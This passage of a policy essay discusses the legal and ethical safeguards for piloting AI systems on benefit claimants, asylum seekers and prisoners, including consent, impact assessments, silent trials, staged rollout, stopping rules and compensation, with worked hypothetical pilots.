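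This is more honest than collecting signatures from people who can't refuse, and it leaves them with some rights. The authority must tell them what it is doing with their data, and if they object, it must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. Before processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment must explain why the processing is necessary, what could go wrong and how the authority will reduce the risks. Where appropriate, the authority must seek the views of the people affected, and if a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection regulator. It does not have to publish the assessment.

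Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. National law can allow such decisions, but only with safeguards. Article 22 may apply even when an official signs each decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow.

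The AI Act requires free consent from people who, according to Recital 43 of the GDPR, are unlikely to be able to give it. Some of these tests can still be lawful, because the recital describes free consent as unlikely rather than impossible, but the operator must ensure that people can refuse without any disadvantage.

### A benefit-fraud pilot, step by step

A hypothetical European city with 10,000 benefit claimants plans a six-month test of a model that flags claims for investigation.

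1. The city checks the banned practices. Since February 2025 the Act has forbidden predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling. A model that scores people only on family type and age comes close to this. One that compares declared income with payroll records does not.
2. It asks whether the model is high-risk. The Annex III list covers systems that help to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The supplier might say that flagging claims is only preparation for a decision, but the Act allows no such exemption for systems that profile people.
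3. The city and the supplier agree their responsibilities in writing, and the supplier submits the plan and registers the test. Claimants can't see the entry unless the supplier agrees.
4. The city considers whether it needs consent. It does, because a welfare office that checks payments is not enforcing criminal law. If fraud investigators with police powers ran the test, the exception might apply, but then no flag could lead to an investigation.
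5. It makes refusal safe. Each claimant gets a letter explaining that those who refuse will go through the ordinary checks, and the caseworkers who decide claims do not see who refused.
6. It keeps the results reversible. No payment stops because of a flag until someone has confirmed the fraud independently, since repaying the money later won't help a family that has already lost its flat.
7. It completes the data protection impact assessment and identifies the law that allows it to use the data. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag likely fraud, because the law behind it was not transparent enough.

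The fifth step leaves the city with less evidence. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and 70% of honest claimants agree to the test but only 10% of the fraudulent ones do. The test includes 6,860 honest claims and 20 fraudulent ones. If the model catches 18 of the 20, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. But the city will learn quite precisely how often the model accuses honest people, which matters most to claimants. It can estimate the catch rate from closed cases without affecting anyone, provided data protection law allows that use of the files.

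### A border pilot, step by step

A border agency might want to try software that estimates which region asylum seekers come from by analysing their speech. Officers would use the estimate when deciding whether to believe a person's stated nationality.

1. The software is high-risk, because the Annex III list includes tools that help to assess evidence in asylum claims.
2. The supplier sends its plan to the market surveillance authority. In this field the authority must be the data protection regulator or a body with comparable independence, which is a real safeguard if it answers within the 30 days.
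3. The supplier registers the test in the secure section of the database, where asylum lawyers can't look it up.
4. The agency needs consent, because examining an asylum claim is not law enforcement. A person in a holding room will probably think that refusing looks like lying, so a signature there would be worth little.
5. The agency might instead describe the software as a way to catch people smugglers and claim the exception. It would have to show that asking for consent would prevent the test, which is hard when officers already have to ask each person to speak into a microphone. Even if it succeeded, officers could not use an estimate against anyone.
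6. It protects children and disabled people specifically, as Article 60 requires. It has no such duty towards adults because they are in detention.
7. It makes sure that any effect can be reversed, which would mean not removing anyone from the country while a decision that relied on the software is open to challenge.
8. It carries out an impact assessment. An estimate of someone's region may reveal their ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary data.

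The agency could avoid the difficulty in the fourth step by recruiting refugees with closed cases and documented nationality, as the Home Office could for age estimation, but it would not learn how border officers react to the estimates. It could also put the software into service before December 2027, and the AI Act would not require it to ask anyone for consent.

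## What can protect people when consent is not possible

Asking people for consent serves several purposes, and an operator who can't achieve all of them may still achieve some, although the AI Act's testing rules treat consent as something an operator either has or lacks. *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* (Dickert, Eyal and colleagues, 2017) lists seven purposes. Four concern the person in the study. Asking tells them that research is happening, lets them decide whether to take part, helps them avoid studies that conflict with their values, and gives them a chance to spot dangers that the researchers missed. The other three are public trust, compliance with regulations, and the integrity of researchers, who have to be honest with themselves about a study before they can explain it to its subjects.

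Dickert and colleagues' main example is a trial, approved under British guidelines, that gave heart attack patients one of two standard blood-thinning drugs at random within minutes of their arrival at hospital. The investigators did not ask for consent first because they thought nobody in that state could weigh the risks. Dickert and colleagues accept this, but argue that doctors could still have mentioned the trial and let patients say no. This would have supported transparency, control, trust and integrity. It would have done little to protect patients' welfare, but that mattered less because both drugs were standard and independent reviewers could check that the trial added little risk.

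Dickert and colleagues also distinguish controlling what happens from authorising it. A person must understand a study and agree voluntarily to authorise it, but needs to understand very little to refuse, and researchers normally accept a refusal without asking for reasons. A prisoner may agree only out of fear, but a refusal given in spite of that fear is probably sincere. An operator can therefore have good reason to respect refusals from people whose agreement would mean little.

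### Notice and a route without the AI system

Even when people cannot refuse a test, an operator can tell them about it, which provides the transparency that consent would have provided and some of the trust. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of whether an intensive care unit should have a senior specialist in the hospital overnight. The researchers assigned the staffing in blocks of seven nights, so patients could not choose it, but the unit could still tell them about the trial. People similar to those being studied can also improve the notice. In a trial of care after a stroke, former patients warned the researchers that the handout should not imply that ordinary care was worse, because worrying about this might interfere with recovery.

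People have control only if they can choose a process without the AI system on equal terms. If claims with an AI summary take six weeks and claims without one take six months, few claimants can realistically refuse.

A caseworker may also find a refusal suspicious and wonder what the claimant is hiding. The operator can conceal refusals by also handling some randomly chosen claimants without the software. If 100 of 1,000 claimants refuse, for example, the office can send 400 of the other 900 down the ordinary route too. Caseworkers then see 500 files without a summary and can't tell who refused, as long as somebody else keeps the list. The 400 also serve as a comparison group. This method fails where the officer who will decide the case watches the person decline, as with a face scan at a border.

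### Representatives, consultation and review

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as hospital wards or villages, to one treatment or another, so people often can't avoid what their group gets. *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) allows a "gatekeeper", someone with legitimate authority over the group, to permit it to take part. Gatekeepers should not consent on behalf of the group's members, and their permission does not replace individual consent. An ethics committee may waive individual consent only if the study would not be feasible otherwise and adds no more than minimal risk. Weijer and colleagues also warn researchers not to randomise groups in the hope of avoiding the need for consent.

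A gatekeeper's permission can therefore protect a group's shared interests and build trust, but it does not protect any member's autonomy. A background paper to the statement, *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, argues that gatekeepers should also have only a limited role in protecting individuals. A prison governor acting as gatekeeper, for example, may want the new software because it saves staff.

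Elected representatives are better placed, but an operator can gain influence over them too. A camp committee that owes its position to the aid agency will hesitate to oppose the agency's project. Letting residents choose the committee for fixed terms helps, as does including people who no longer depend on the operator, such as refugees whose status is settled. Even independent representatives can be overruled, as Amsterdam's Participation Council was when the city piloted its welfare model against the council's advice.

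American rules for emergency medical research go further in protecting people who cannot consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, a review board may approve a trial on patients in a life-threatening condition who cannot consent in time, if they stand to benefit directly. Beforehand, the researchers must consult representatives of the patients' communities and publicly disclose the plan and its risks. An independent committee monitors the data. Researchers must tell patients or their families as soon as feasible, let them leave without penalty, and publish the results. The US health department has an almost identical waiver, but it does not apply to research involving prisoners, according to UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings*. Patients enrolled under these rules have more protection in place of consent than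 asylum seekers whose interviews the Home Office's software summarises.

Consultation can protect people's welfare as well as show them respect. Largent and colleagues describe a trial that assigned some dialysis centres to give new patients sessions of at least four and a quarter hours, compared with the usual average of about three and a half. Too few patients had the longer sessions, mainly because they did not want to stay longer than others at the same centre, so the researchers stopped the trial early. They later thought more consultation beforehand might have led to a better design.

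Largent and colleagues do not give the people consulted a veto, and they concede that some investigators will consult only for show. They advise researchers to start consulting while the design can still change, and to look for people who will not simply approve the plan. An operator could also publish what it changed as a result, which would make it awkward to change nothing.

Independent review before a test mainly protects welfare, and it gives the public some reason for trust. But a committee may do little more than approve what it receives. Largent and colleagues note that review boards reach different decisions even on the same study, and *Cluster-Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* reports that such trials increasingly waive consent without proper justification. A reviewer whom the operator appoints and pays has even less reason to object. It would help if another body appointed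 the reviewers and they published their reasons and the number of proposals they had rejected. They should also be able to halt a test after it starts, because the most useful evidence about a system comes from its use.

### Silent trials, stages and stopping rules

A silent trial provides some of the protection that consent gives to people's welfare. The model runs on live cases, but officials do not see its output. Reviewers compare the output with what officials decided or with what happened later. People still need to be given notice, because the operator is using their data.

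Silent trials can also give cleaner evidence than live ones. Suppose a model predicts which inmates will get into fights. If officers see the predictions, they may move a high-scoring inmate to another wing. When no fight follows, nobody can tell whether the move prevented it or the model was wrong. If officers don't see the predictions, the inmates' later behaviour shows how accurate they were. But a silent model may detect something urgent, such as a planned suicide. The operator has to decide beforehand which warnings reviewers will pass on, and tell people, even though passing on warnings makes the trial slightly less silent.

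Testing how officials respond means letting the system affect real cases, and doing this in stages limits the damage. If a fault seriously harms one person in 500, an agency that uses the system on 50,000 people at once would seriously harm about 100 of them. A first stage with 1,000 people would harm about two, with an 86% chance of harming at least one, so anyone monitoring the results would have a good chance of finding the fault. A fault that harms one person in 10,000 would probably not appear in the first stage, which is why monitoring has to continue after the last one.

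A stopping rule sets in advance which result will end the test. Without one, an operator that has spent money and made promises can explain away each bad result. Some rules should end the test after a single event, such as a wrongful detention. Others are based on rates and need enough cases that a run of bad luck doesn't trigger them.

### Compensation and reopened cases

The AI Act's testing rules allow for decisions to be reversed, but reversal doesn't make up for the months someone spent without money or in detention, so the operator should compensate them too. It should also record which cases each version of the system affected. If a version proves faulty, the operator can then reopen those cases itself, including those of people who never complained because they didn't know anything was wrong.

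Compensation makes up for some of the harm people could have avoided by refusing, but it comes too late to give them a choice. It also gives the operator a reason to look for errors before they become expensive.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Several of these safeguards appear in a longer list by van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can be the main test for new technology. It may be impossible to find everyone affected, one person could block something that benefits many, and nobody can be fully informed about risks that nobody yet knows. The framework instead adapts four principles from medical ethics:

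- To avoid harm, the operator should first use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. It should then monitor the experiment while protecting privacy, be willing and able to change or stop it, contain the risks, and scale up deliberately. It should also avoid becoming locked in to the technology or weakening society's ability to cope with surprises.
- To do good, the operator needs a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
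- To respect autonomy, the operator should inform the subjects, get approval from a democratically legitimate body, let the subjects influence the experiment and let them withdraw.
- To be just, the operator should leave out vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure that they particularly benefit. It should also share risks and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

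Van de Poel thus replaces individual consent with collective approval. A majority could then sacrifice a few people for the common good, and van de Poel relies on the subjects' influence, their right to withdraw and the conditions of justice to prevent this. But asylum seekers and most prisoners have no vote in the body that approves the experiment, and an inmate whose every call goes through a model can't withdraw. Protection for such people has to depend more on their influence over the experiment and the conditions of justice. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where withdrawing may also be difficult.

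### Police tests and people nobody can name

The law professor Elizabeth Joh makes a related proposal for policing in *Reckless Automation in Policing* (2022). She asks police forces to think of new automated tools as experiments on communities, and to judge them by the Belmont Report's three principles. One of her examples is a list that the Chicago police began using in 2012, which gave people who had been arrested a score for their risk of shooting someone or being shot. By 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, including most of the city's Black men in their twenties. Officers visited the homes of people with high scores. The police dropped the programme in 2019. In 2020 an inspector general found that the scores had been unreliable and may have led to harsher charges against people whose earlier arrests had never ended in a conviction.

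Applying the Belmont principles in 2012 would have led to the right questions: whether anyone had consulted residents, whether the visits did more good than harm, and why the burden fell so heavily on young Black men. But Joh does not suggest applying review boards' technical rules directly to policing, and federal research rules exclude data collected for criminal investigations. Without an outside body to insist on answers, a police force could ask itself these questions and approve its own project, so Joh's proposal needs to come with independent review.

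Police tests in public places raise a further difficulty, which Mollen calls the identification problem. Researchers owe many duties to particular people, and on an open street they often can't tell who those people are. If they don't know who took part, they can't ask for consent, let someone withdraw, explain the test afterwards, protect vulnerable subjects or compensate the injured. France did not offer compensation for its nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara until 2010, by which time many victims had died or were hard to identify.

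How serious the problem is depends on how much control researchers have over the setting. Facebook could identify every account in its study of moods, and Amazon could identify the workers in a warehouse where it tested a robot. But Dutch police who analysed the movements of people on a nightlife street could not easily have identified them. Mollen thinks the failure is worse when researchers could identify people but don't.

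Refugees, prisoners and benefit claimants are easy to identify because their names are in registers, often with their photographs or fingerprints. An office that can stop a claimant's payment can also send them a letter. American emergency researchers may skip consent only if they have no reasonable way to identify future subjects in advance, and an asylum ministry could not meet that condition. The people inmates phone are not in the prison's register, but the phone system can play them a message. For crowds, Mollen cites researchers who point out that governments already reach millions of people with radio announcements, billboards and phone alerts.

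### The cost of waiting

Safeguards delay useful tools, and delay can hurt the same people the safeguards protect. If the Home Office had withheld its summarisation tool from half its units for two months, it would have missed out on saving about 6,700 hours of caseworkers' time, based on the time saved in the pilot and the outside estimate of cases. Someone waiting for an asylum decision could reasonably resent losing those savings.

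An agency can avoid part of the delay by consulting people and running a silent trial while it negotiates the contract and trains staff. It can also match the safeguards to the stakes. Largent and colleagues want more consultation the more a trial changes patients' care. By the same reasoning, software that helps staff find a form needs little more than a notice. MacKay and Chakrabarti's case for overlapping safeguards is strongest where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. In those cases a few months' delay seems justified, because a faster decision does not help claimants if it misses the central fact of their claim.

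### A prison pilot, step by step

A hypothetical American state prison has 1,200 inmates, who make 30,000 phone calls a month. A supplier offers it a model that flags calls about planned violence or smuggling. As with the Securus pilot, the prison can't rely on consent.

Suppose one call in 1,000 concerns such a plan, and the model catches 80% of those calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Each month it flags 24 calls correctly and 150 wrongly, so about six flags in seven are false. Officers now listen to 600 randomly chosen calls a month, which on average include less than one such plan. The model could therefore help a great deal, but a flag is never enough evidence to punish anyone.

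The warden proposes the pilot, but only a panel can approve it. The state's ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints, appoints the panel. Its members include a statistician, a defence lawyer, a prison officer, an inmate's relative and two former inmates who are no longer on parole, so that the warden has no power over them. Inmates elect a council to comment on the plan. The council has no veto, but the panel must publish a reply to each objection.

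Two weeks before the pilot starts, someone other than a guard explains it to every inmate in a language they understand and leaves a written copy. Anyone they phone hears a message before the call connects. Calls to lawyers, doctors and the ombudsman go through lines not connected to the model. Inmates can't opt out of the monitoring, but they can keep their calls out of the supplier's training data. The prison also provides free post so that avoiding the phone costs them less.

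| Stage | Calls covered | Who sees the flags | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, three months | All 90,000 | Two reviewers outside the prison | At least one flag in ten is right |
| One wing of 300 inmates, three months | About 22,500 | Trained officers, who must listen to the whole call | No stopping rule has applied |
| Half the wings, chosen by lot, six months | About 90,000 | The same officers | Less violence or smuggling than in the other wings |

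During the silent trial, the reviewers pass on only threats to life, and inmates know this from the start. The reviewers can measure false flags by listening to the flagged calls. Missed plans are harder to measure, because the model would miss about 18 in three months and a random sample of 2,000 unflagged calls would probably contain none of them. Volunteers therefore record staged calls about smuggling, and the reviewers count how many the model flags.

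Once officers see the flags, the pilot stops the same day if the model analyses a call to a lawyer, if anyone punishes an inmate because of a flag alone, or if an inmate is treated worse for complaining. It also stops if seven or fewer of the first 100 flags are right. A model as good as the supplier promised would have only about a 3% chance of failing this rule, while a model with one correct flag in 20 would have an 87% chance. Any panel member can stop the pilot, but only the full panel can restart it. If nothing stops it sooner, the pilot ends after a year unless the panel publishes its reasons for letting the prison keep the model.

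Before the test starts, the supplier pays into a compensation fund that the ombudsman controls. If a false flag leads to a punishment, the prison restores any lost privileges and the original release date and clears the inmate's record, and the fund pays a fixed sum for each day of the punishment. Relatives whose visits the prison cancelled get their travel costs back. In the second stage, about 112 flags would be false. If one in ten still led to ten days' punishment, at $50 a day, the fund would pay about $5,500. If a stopping rule applies, the panel reopens every case in which an officer saw a flag, without inmates having to ask.
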